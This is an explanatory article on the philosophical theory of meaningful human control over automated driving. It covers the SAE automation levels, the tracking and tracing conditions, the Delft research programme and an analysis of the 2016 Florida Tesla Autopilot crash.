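# Meaningful Human Control of Automated Driving and the Handover to Drivers

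## What automated driving asks of people, and what meaningful human control means

Automated driving uses hardware and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Many cars with such systems drive themselves for only part of a journey and depend on a person in the driver's seat to supervise the system or take the wheel when the car signals. Meaningful human control is a philosophical theory of what it takes for people to control such a machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. The idea began in the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands later developed it for cars. The theory bears on whether the person in the driver's seat can keep the car safe and whether others can fairly blame that person after a crash.

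### The levels of automation on one trip

A single commute can put a driver under three different duties. The driver first drives to the motorway by hand. On the motorway, the driver switches on a system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, and then has to watch both the road and the system. When traffic slows to a crawl, the driver switches on a second system that does all the driving. The driver may now stop watching but must be ready to take over. When the jam clears, the car signals, and the driver has to be driving again within seconds.

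The usual vocabulary for these duties comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. It sorts driving systems into six levels according to how the work is divided between the driver and the system. That work consists of steering, braking and accelerating, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include choosing where to go.

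| Level | What the car does while the system is on | What the person does | Who responds when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or briefly intervenes | Drives | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Either steers or manages speed | Does the rest and supervises | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watches the road constantly and corrects the car | The driver |
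| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Stays ready to take over | The person on call |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Rides as a passenger | The car |
| 5, full automation | Does all the driving wherever a typically skilled person could | Rides as a passenger | The car |

The levels apply to whichever system is running at a given moment, so the commuter's car operates at Levels 0, 2 and 3 on the way to the office.

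The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system. SAE International gives the example of a system that works only in slow traffic on motorway-type roads, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A car can leave such a domain without moving far, if rain starts or the traffic jam clears. The limits of the domain can also be unclear. A system that needs visible lane lines may use its map and the car in front to get across a short stretch of faded paint, but hand the driving back on a longer stretch.

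At that edge, or when something breaks, the car or a person has to respond, which SAE International calls the fallback. At Level 4 the car responds by itself with a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as parking on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. At Level 3 the car issues a takeover request, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on the person to respond. Some Level 3 cars can park themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot do so every time it is needed.

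Levels 2 and 3 require different kinds of attention. A Level 2 driver must monitor and may not wait for an alarm. The person on call at Level 3 only has to be receptive, as someone can notice a fire alarm without watching it. But they must respond to more than the car's signals. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, SAE International expects them to feel it and step in, even without a takeover request.

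The levels of automation describe roles, not how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road is neglecting the driver's role but still has it, and a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still, by definition, the person expected to take over when needed. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it intends the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify that the level is correct. A buyer can therefore learn from the level what the manufacturer expects of the person in the seat, but experiments are needed to find out whether people can do it.

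SAE International also strongly discourages the phrase "the driver has control", because lawyers, engineers and ordinary speakers mean different things by "control". The philosophers had the same difficulty with the word. Anyone who uses it should first say which kind of control they mean.

### Why being present, or being liable, is not control

Interest in meaningful human control grew out of questions about blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias began from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among suitable actions. Matthias argued that a machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator. The manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior and, by using it as specified, accepts responsibility for the results.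 Even a candle has an unwritten manual, which is the common understanding of how candles behave. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and uses that record to steer, but falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its choice on experience it gathered after landing. Neither had enough control to be blamed. This is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no person can fittingly be held responsible for it. Society has always absorbed some such accidents through taxes and insurance,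 but Matthias expected the gap to widen as these machines spread into ordinary life.

A similar gap can open even with a car that doesn't learn on the road, if the driver has a duty but not the means to carry it out. The maker of a partly automated car uses the manual to give the driver the job of watching. On Matthias's account, control should pass to the driver along with that job, and it does so only if the driver can foresee what the car will do and act in time.

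Later work widened the notion beyond blame. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves the blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot understand what the system did and explain it to others. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain it to the body they answer to. In an active responsibility gap, people cannot meet their obligations regarding the system. For drivers, the active responsibility gap comes first, because a driver who cannot keep watch cannot prevent the crash that later raises questions of blame and accountability. Some philosophers deny that AI creates such gaps, or that they are new, but Santoni de Sio and colleagues reject that view.

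Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that control takes more than keeping a human "in the loop" or passing a law that makes somebody liable. A person in the loop may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. Or the person may lack information and options, as when the job amounts to "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they borrow from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two analysts of military technology. A driver who grabs the wheel at the last instant, too startled to judge the situation and mistaken about what the car was going to do, affects the outcome but does not control it in the sense that responsibility requires.

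Tort and strict liability require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, whereas criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature can make the driver liable without making the driver any more able to prevent a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that verdicts against people who lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to obtain in court.

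### From weapons to a theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human action. Critics objected that such weapons could not tell combatants from civilians or judge what force is proportionate. Some held that no machine should decide over life and death, however good its judgement. Others feared that nobody would be held responsible for a war crime. The campaign group Article 36 turned these concerns into a principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. Many scholars and governments welcomed it. Denmark told other states that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. But nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so lawyers and engineers could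 not derive rules from it.

The proposals differed on how directly a person must be involved in an attack. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Roorda thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures could secure control even if no operator was involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders under present procedures understand autonomous weapons well enough to exercise it.

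They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza for their own theory. In 1998, Fischer and Ravizza gave an account of when people are responsible for everyday actions. They are compatibilists, which means they hold that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has ordinary causes. This matters for machines because if responsibility depended on a special human power outside the chain of causes, handing any decision to a machine might destroy responsibility for it.

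On their account, a person is responsible for an action when the process that leads to it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, which means that in a fair range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to do otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic does not meet this condition if they see someone in the street who needs help and agree that helping is right, but still cannot go outside. Second, the process must be the person's own. The person must see that their choices affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects, and must have good evidence for both beliefs. A process produced by brainwashing is not the person's own. Someone who tosses a coin over an important matter still meets the condition, because they chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it afterwards.

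Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process. When people act through a car's software, the software is part of what must respond to reasons. This is their version of the first condition, which they call tracking. Their version of the second, tracing, requires that some person be able to take responsibility for what the software does.

### Tracking

Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably and verifiably be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and devices lie between a person and the final effect. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their true belief follows the fact, so that they would not hold it if the fact were otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to machines, requiring a machine's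 behaviour to follow both the morally relevant facts and people's reasons, and to change when either changes.

Good results alone do not establish tracking. In one example, an image classifier separates photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it relies on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A car could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it slows down outside a school because its map marks the street as a slow zone. On most afternoons, it appears to be slowing for the children. But if it does not slow for children on an unmarked street round the corner, then it was only following the map. The driver, the parents and the road authority want it to slow to keep children safe, and that reason played no part in its behaviour.

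The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not settle whose reasons count. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose all the traffic rules set by public authorities and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not an individual driver's private interpretation of them. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has that weapon under meaningful human control, because the commander understands the weapon and it does what the commander wants. Control in this sense does not make a system good, but it does mean that the attack can be attributed to a person.

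### Tracing

Philosophers already used the term "tracing" for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's past to a chain of people with intelligent machines among them.

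Their tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, of whom two things are true together:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may bring about in the world.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately direct moral reactions at them, given the system's effects and their own role.

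Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how a dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or the automated system can drive, can fall short of meaningful human control (other authors use the term "dual-mode" more narrowly). In their example, the manufacturer knows the limits of the system, and perhaps those of its drivers, but uses the terms and conditions to shift all responsibility for the resulting accidents to the drivers. The driver knows who will be blamed, but badly overestimates the car or their own ability to retake the wheel. The condition fails because the manufacturer has the knowledge while the driver is held accountable. The 2018 wording requires a single individual to have both the knowledge and the accountability. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also allow a group of persons to have both, which makes the condition easier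 to meet for a product of large engineering teams.

The main purpose of tracing is to ensure that someone in the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm; finding a culprit afterwards is secondary. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that pilots should check, before relying on a cockpit's systems, whether those systems will let them do their duty, and that designers owe them a cockpit that makes this check feasible. By the same reasoning, drivers should find out what a driving system can do before switching it on, and the maker should build and explain it so that an ordinary buyer can find this out.

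### Control by degrees and at a distance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, but the responsiveness that tracking requires need only be sufficient for the setting. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio move further from a pass-or-fail test by treating both conditions as criteria for judging how far a system is under control. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, several people can control one car, each to a different extent, and a person's control increases with their practical skill in using the system and their knowledge of how it works. The people whose reasons the car tracks need not be the ones who satisfy tracing.

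A car can be under meaningful human control without anyone operating it. In the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, control means that a driver can directly steer the vehicle. Under the newer theory, a road authority can help control cars it does not operate. If a car cannot safely mix with cyclists and pedestrians, separate lanes may be enough to keep it under meaningful human control, because they remove the situations in which it would fail to respond to the right reasons. A Level 4 car with a sleeping passenger could in principle meet the standard through its designers and regulators, while a Level 2 car could fail to meet it even with an alert driver.

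Such breadth invites the complaint that the theory is vague. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, report criticisms that the concept is ill-defined, ignores the context of operation and gives designers nothing concrete to work with. Among other remedies, they propose adding moral limits to the operational design domain, so that designers state where a system ought not to operate as well as where it cannot. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the concept by its purpose, as the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. This description does not specify how much control is needed, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede that their theory does not determine how much makes a person a suitable target for moral responsibility. One can use tracking and tracing to argue that the commuter has more control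 under one design than under another, but a court will need further premises to decide whether this driver had enough control on the day of the crash.

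## The Dutch research programme on control of automated driving

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory was still an unpublished manuscript when Santoni de Sio first applied it to road policy. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that manages the main Dutch roads, had commissioned a white paper from Delft on the ethics of automated driving. In that paper, *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) advised the Netherlands to introduce automation gradually and keep it under meaningful human control. In a later research project, philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers tried to turn the theory into something that carmakers and licensing authorities could use.

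### The white paper of 2016

Public debate at the time focused on dilemmas in which a driverless car must choose whom to hit. Santoni de Sio granted that these cases had drawn attention to the ethics of automated driving, but they assumed one distant future and covered one rare emergency. The white paper instead examined how designers and policymakers could prevent such emergencies. It treated the road, the law and user training as things to design along with the car.

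Drawing on conversations with the Delft transport engineer Bart van Arem, Santoni de Sio expected automation to arrive by two routes over the following 10 to 15 years. On the first, ordinary cars would gain automated functions until they became dual-mode vehicles, perhaps with the automated mode limited to special conditions such as well-mapped motorways. The second began with "pods", small computer-driven vehicles that already ran slowly on separate tracks. They would move into ordinary traffic and go faster, watched continuously by a person who might be in a distant control room.

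For dual-mode cars, the white paper favoured a clear division of tasks between driver and system. For pods, Santoni de Sio saw an advantage in supervision by trained professionals, away from the time pressure and emotion of the road. That advantage is limited, because a supervisor who must stop a pod in mixed traffic has no more time than a driver would. Cities would also need substantial rebuilding before pods could run widely.

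Santoni de Sio considered full automation neither realistic nor desirable in the short run, because such cars would have to learn on public roads for a long time. He compared this to testing a medicine's safety by trial and error on the market, which society does not let companies do. Several Japanese cities offered a model for safer testing. They had set up special zones where robots that had passed laboratory tests could operate among the public, with warning signs and information for anyone entering.

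While Santoni de Sio was writing the white paper, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer in Florida and the Tesla's driver died. Santoni de Sio took no position on the cause, arguing that whether the technology or the driver had failed made little difference to designers and policymakers, whose question was whether a better design of the car, the road or the rules could have prevented the death. In *'Meaningful human control' should ground moral choices re automated driving*, Connekt (2016) reported that experts at the seminars it had hosted that year advised that people should always keep control over the system's behaviour. Connekt called this advice remarkable.

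### Three disciplines and their partners

The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) helped fund the project that followed, which ran at Delft from 2017 to 2021 under the number MVI.16.044. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe each discipline's task. The philosophers had to define meaningful human control for cars and work out how it relates to moral and legal responsibility. The behavioural scientists studied how automation changes people's abilities and motivation, and which abilities people would need to keep such a car under control. The traffic engineers asked how to secure control on roads where people and machines constantly react to each other, without making traffic less efficient.

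In *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2018) proposed first agreeing on a small set of notions of control that all three disciplines could share, then testing the resulting framework through empirical research and with prototype vehicles. TU Delft's project page, *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems*, lists dual-mode vehicles, remotely controlled pods and truck platoons (lorries that follow one another closely under linked automatic control) as case studies. It also gives the working hypothesis that more automation need not mean less human control.

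The partners were organisations that would have to apply the results. An early list in *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a notice from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, includes the infrastructure ministry, Rijkswaterstaat, the vehicle authority RDW, the driver licensing body CBR, a law firm, the transport operator Transdev, and the manufacturers Toyota and DAF Trucks. The list in AMS Institute's *Who is in control of self-driving cars?* includes the insurers Achmea and Nationale Nederlanden and the motorists' association ANWB, but no vehicle manufacturer, although Santoni de Sio and colleagues thank car manufacturers for their collaboration. Manufacturers and road operators were to receive design advice, insurers and lawyers ideas for liability schemes, and licensing bodies data for new procedures.

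Santoni de Sio expected that keeping the partners involved would be hard because they "tend to work in their own rhythm", the Delft Design for Values Institute reported in *Bridging the Gap Between New Technology and Safety & Responsibility* (2018).

All six researchers combined their fields in one early paper. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, examined three crashes: the one in Florida, one in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and one in California in which a Tesla hit a parked police car. In each case the system was steering and braking while the person's job was to watch. The psychologists' evidence shows that people monitor machines badly, so nobody could reasonably expect the drivers to do this job well. This gap in control is missed if control only means operating the car, because the system was doing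 that. The researchers urged approval authorities to look for such gaps before a car reaches the road. However, their argument relies on general findings about attention. They knew that the Uber operator was distracted, but not what state the two Tesla drivers were in.

### The core components

The three disciplines needed a common description of the car to work on it together. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) broke automated driving down into core components, mainly those of the vehicle and the driver, so that an analyst could follow the chain of control from one to the next. The full taxonomy has four categories: vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment. For example, a camera would belong to the vehicle, a driver's knowledge of the system to the driver, a faded lane marking to the infrastructure, and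 heavy rain to the environment. A failure to keep in lane might involve all four, in which case an account that considers only the driver would miss most of the causes.

Each discipline used this breakdown differently. The behavioural scientists used it to list what automation demands of people and compare these demands with what people can do. They found the critical mismatch around Level 3. They also found very little research on how people and automated systems interact over strategic decisions, such as planning a journey, where people's values and goals matter most. The philosophers' two conditions, tracking and tracing, each gained a working tool. Tracking gained a proximity scale that orders human reasons, and tracing gained a scoring table called the evaluation cascade.

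The engineers went furthest, by trying to express the connections between components as equations. They simulated a highly automated car on an urban road that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. Santoni de Sio and colleagues take this as a demonstration that engineers can use meaningful human control to design and optimise a system. The demonstration is limited because the researchers wrote equations only for the variables this case required and filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions, for instance about how drivers learn. They wrote no equation for the influence of society's values on acceptable risk because describing it would be a massive undertaking, even though the theory was meant to make the car respond to such values.

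### Who controls a zebra crossing

In a city, cars share the road with pedestrians and cyclists, who move more freely than motorway traffic and have to guess what an automated car will do. Some may also step into the road because they know the car will brake. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, began with three remedies that the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had compared, and found a moral drawback in each.

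Designers could make automated cars drive like people, even speeding where everyone speeds, which would make the cars easier for other road users to predict. But the designers would in effect be legalising offences, which is the legislature's job. A human driver who breaks a rule to avoid a worse harm can also have to justify it to a judge, and it is doubtful whether a machine could be held to account similarly.

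Alternatively, people could adapt to the machines, with speed limiters and alcohol locks in cars and perhaps wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian is in danger. This upholds the law but reduces freedom and privacy. It is also unfair to pedestrians, who had no choice about the arrival of automated cars. The remaining option is for the car to hand difficult situations to its driver. That brings back the dangers of a sudden handover and the problem of manufacturers shifting responsibility to drivers by contract.

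Mecacci and colleagues attribute these problems to someone lacking moral control they ought to have. They therefore ask who should control which part of the traffic system, and when. Their example is a zebra crossing with four levels of people: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users (level 1), drivers and passengers (level 2), the manufacturer's designers (level 3) and the road authority (level 4). Level 1 has priority, but the system follows its reasons only if they are compatible with those of every higher level. Otherwise, the system follows the next lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above it.

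Suppose a pedestrian crosses lawfully. The cars stop, and if a driver wants to carry on, the car does not hand over the controls. Now suppose the pedestrian stands on the crossing to hold up traffic. This conflicts with the law at level 4, so priority passes to the people in the cars, who may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian. They still may not hit the pedestrian, whose safety is protected by the law and society's values. Control moves from one group to another as their reasons change, without any group losing it permanently.

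One objection is that pedestrians always want slower cars, so drivers would never get their way. Mecacci and colleagues answer that safety is not the only value people hold, and that the system could permit some speeding where little is at risk. This comes close to the law-breaking by design that they criticised earlier, unless the road authority sets the tolerance. They also suggest educating pedestrians for their role as controllers, which adds to the burden on the people they wanted to spare.

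The practical difficulty is greater, because a car would have to distinguish a pedestrian who is blocking the road on purpose from one who is hesitating. Mecacci and colleagues accept that the system would need this sensitivity and leave its feasibility to further research. They expect clever street layouts and physical barriers to solve much of the problem without human-level AI.

### What the project did not test

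The zebra crossing was an exercise on paper, and most of the project's other applications were desk research or simulation. The pandemic disrupted the driver experiments most. The behavioural scientists had prepared a large simulator study of how personality affects a driver's workload and performance after a takeover request. Covid-19 restrictions reduced it to two studies with one participant each, in which the lead researchers were the drivers. These showed that a measure of heart-rate variation can detect changes in workload during a takeover, and that the planned experiment could distinguish between more and less urgent requests. The two studies helped prepare for a study of drivers, but their results cannot be generalised to drivers as a group.

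Earlier questionnaires had reached more people. In one, with 120 respondents, trust in automated driving was broadly similar across personalities. Another preliminary result was that what drivers intend does not always match what they do. This complicates the theory, because a designer who wants a car to track its driver's reasons has to decide whether to follow the intention or the behaviour.

The 2018 plan included tests with prototype vehicles, but Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that they had only limited feedback from pilots and field trials. They considered only safety and responsibility, not other values such as privacy and fairness, and did not work out which institutions would apply the framework.

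### Policy influence and later work

Santoni de Sio and colleagues nevertheless report an influence on policy. They say that stakeholders carried the findings into the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility, the United Nations work on harmonising vehicle regulations, and the Dutch law on experiments with self-driving vehicles. The link to the expert group was direct, since Santoni de Sio co-wrote its report. For the UN work and the Dutch law, the researchers name no provision that changed as a result.

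Work on the theory continued at Delft after the funding ended. The university had already launched AiTech, a broader initiative on meaningful human control, in 2018. On 1 October 2024 it opened a Centre for Meaningful Human Control, whose remit extends beyond driving to any system with autonomous capabilities. AlgoSoc's announcement, *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), describes the driving project as one of the centre's forerunners and credits this earlier work with influencing Dutch and EU policy documents.

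The researchers launched a handbook on the subject at the same event. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George based on their chapter, arranges the components in three layers of humans, vehicles and infrastructure. They imagine an automated car stuck behind double-parked vehicles because its safety settings forbid it to cross a solid line. A traffic management centre can give it permission to cross once. The car then departs from a traffic rule because an identifiable person has judged that it should, which avoids the objection to cars that imitate human offences. They want governments to take the lead by listing the human reasons that matter and the people who supervise, and then looking for gaps.

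The programme now includes Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, defended at Delft on 10 June 2026. An Indonesian government fund paid for it, but van Arem and Calvert supervised it and Santoni de Sio sat on the committee. Suryana starts from the complaint that automated cars can be too cautious, rigid or hard to understand. Engineers have tried to fix this by imitating human behaviour or adding ethical rules, often without a principled account of why a car should behave a certain way in a given situation.

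Suryana aims to supply that account and build it into the car. Suryana interviewed experts about the reasons that matter in everyday manoeuvres, then translated such reasons into a form that software can use. A supervisory layer evaluates the car's possible paths against these reasons. It works alongside the existing planning and control software, so engineers need not design a new controller. This work continues the engineering task that the original project began with its simulated cyclist.

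The dissertation also uses a simulator experiment and interviews with users of partly automated cars to examine whether meaningful human control can be measured in practice. Suryana concludes that it can be observed while people and automation interact, provided that researchers combine what people report with objective data. One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control", so Suryana doesn't expect any system to achieve it completely.

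Driving data can capture some aspects of the tracking condition in particular encounters on the road, but Suryana found that the tracing condition cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. An investigator with a complete record of a drive would still have to ask the people involved what they understood about the car and their own responsibility for it.

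## Whether the car responds to the right human reasons

The tracking condition requires a car's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but it does not list those people or rank their reasons. A carmaker needs both the list and the ranking, because a driver in a hurry, a cyclist and a road authority often want different things from the same car. To address this problem, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from a description of driving that traffic engineers and psychologists already used.

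### From driving tasks to reasons

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels of task. At the strategic level, the driver plans the trip, including the destination and route. At the tactical level, the driver carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking. At the operational level, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates. Higher levels constrain lower ones. For example, a driver who plans to leave the motorway at the next exit has to change lanes, which requires steering.

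Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used this scheme to define control. Under their definition, a car is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They found the definition too weak. Someone who types in a destination would count as controlling the car at the strategic level, even without understanding how the car turns that plan into movements. The definition also applies to software. The car's computer has operational control whenever the wheels follow its commands, but only a human can be responsible for a crash. An analyst who treats the computer and a human as equal controllers can easily overlook a responsibility gap.

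Michon's levels also cover only the driver's own plans. To go further, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that an intention can be part of the action itself, as when someone opens a door on purpose, or more distant, as when someone enters a flat in order to steal. Michael Bratman showed how distant intentions form plans that coordinate nearer ones, and Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can play a similar role. One movement can therefore have many correct explanations. A driver might move right to leave the motorway, but also to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day.

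The proximity scale puts such reasons in order, according to how closely they bear on the car's behaviour.

| Reason | Example | Who typically has it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Brake now | Driver | Operational |
| Intention to carry out a manoeuvre | Overtake the lorry ahead | Driver | Tactical |
| Plan | Get home safely tonight | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
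| Norm or value | Keep to the speed limit | Government, society | None |

The scale is continuous, and the classes are only a convenience. Distant reasons are usually more complex and take effect through nearer ones. For example, a driver carries out a plan to go home through many turns and changes of speed. Nearness depends only on the order of the reasons, regardless of any delay before the vehicle moves. An operator on Earth who wants to steer a Mars vehicle away from a crater has a very near reason, even if the vehicle responds 14 minutes later. People can also have a distant reason without any near ones. A train passenger may want to reach a certain town but have no intentions about when the train should brake.

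### The Florida crash of May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 miles per hour and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the drive in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), partly from data the car had stored.

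Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was steering the car and controlling its speed. Tesla had not designed it to recognise vehicles crossing the car's path, and it did not detect the lorry. The car therefore gave no collision warning and did not brake. The car's driver did not brake or steer either, although the weather was clear and he and the lorry driver could each have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react. The car driver's last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph where the limit was 65 mph.

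Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car responded to its driver's nearest reasons. It would slow down when he pressed the brake and return control to him when he took the wheel. He would have avoided the crash if he had braked in time. That would be enough for a car without automation. But this driver had handed over the steering and braking while still intending to arrive alive, and the car did not reliably respond to that more distant reason. It could not perceive the lorry. It also had not detected earlier that the driver was in no state to step in, so it did not slow down and stop at the roadside. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, because the design let the driver stop looking after his own safety without ensuring that the car would do so instead.

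They also write that the driver did not react to repeated requests to stay alert, but the NTSB's data show that he touched the wheel each time before the warnings reached the second, louder chime. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and went on to sound a first chime six times. If he had ignored the whole sequence, the car would have stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Tesla had therefore already built a rough version of the fallback that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted, but a driver could keep resetting it by briefly touching the wheel.

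This correction strengthens their argument. The driver's safety depended on whether he was watching the road, but Autopilot measured force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB concluded is a poor substitute. The Tesla was responding to a proxy for the driver's attention, much like the car that slows for a school zone on its map rather than for the children.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting drivers disengage for long periods and use the automation on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, including on this highway with its crossing traffic. The US road safety regulator found no defect,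 since the systems had performed as designed. Both findings can be true, because the regulator compared the car with its design, whereas tracking is judged against what people need from the car.

Tesla soon changed the software so that automatic steering switched off for up to an hour after three alerts. This made resetting the warnings harder, but the alerts still depended on detecting the driver's hands on the wheel. The NTSB asked manufacturers to find better ways to sense a driver's engagement and to restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for.

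The crash also raises doubts about tracing, which requires someone to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's analysis, as summarised by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, the driver may have had no training in supervising a partly automated car or staying attentive while doing so. He may not have known the limits of his own abilities in this new role. The name "Autopilot", or a lack of experience, may have weakened his sense that he was fully responsible for what the car did. If so, he was not fully to blame.

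These are possibilities, and the investigators could not establish why he was inattentive. They did find that the way he used the system showed a lack of understanding of its limits. Inexperience is the weakest suggested explanation, since he had bought the car new in 2015. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, supported the point about the name. He wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is on, but ordinary buyers may conclude from the word that they can stop paying attention. He added that very few owners read the manual, where Tesla had put its warnings.

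### Two rules for conflicting reasons

The driver's choice of 74 mph set one of his reasons against a public norm, and the car followed the driver. On that type of road, Tesla's software would have allowed up to 90. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple procedure that would have given the opposite result:

- Respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
- Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

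The zebra-crossing scheme applies the same idea to groups of people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate it for a single car with two invented drivers on a foggy night. Lucy distrusts automation and drives herself, which the car permits. When she unknowingly heads for a wreck in her lane, the car steers around it, because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with the automation on. He knows he ought to stop and help but would rather go home, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disables both, pulls over and calls the emergency services. A legal duty to rescue, which is further along the scale, overrides John's plan to go home.

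Many readers will accept Lucy's car more easily than John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not campaigning for cars that enforce the duty to rescue, and that other procedures could leave drivers more freedom. They write that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. The scale can show which of two reasons is more distant, but greater distance does not make a reason more important.

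They expect people and well-designed roads to make up for some of what the software cannot interpret, as at the zebra crossing. They also conclude that better automation can increase human control. For example, a car that had recognised the lorry would have served its driver's intention to arrive alive without requiring him to do more.

### Overtaking a cyclist, in numbers

The two rules can keep a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, however little harm a brief crossing would do. The driver wants to pass, but the law forbids crossing the line, and the law prevails because it is the more distant reason. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites a real Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on such a road. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically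 Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), only one expert explicitly said that the car should follow the cyclist, and that expert was also the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles. Several others expected the driver to take the wheel and overtake.

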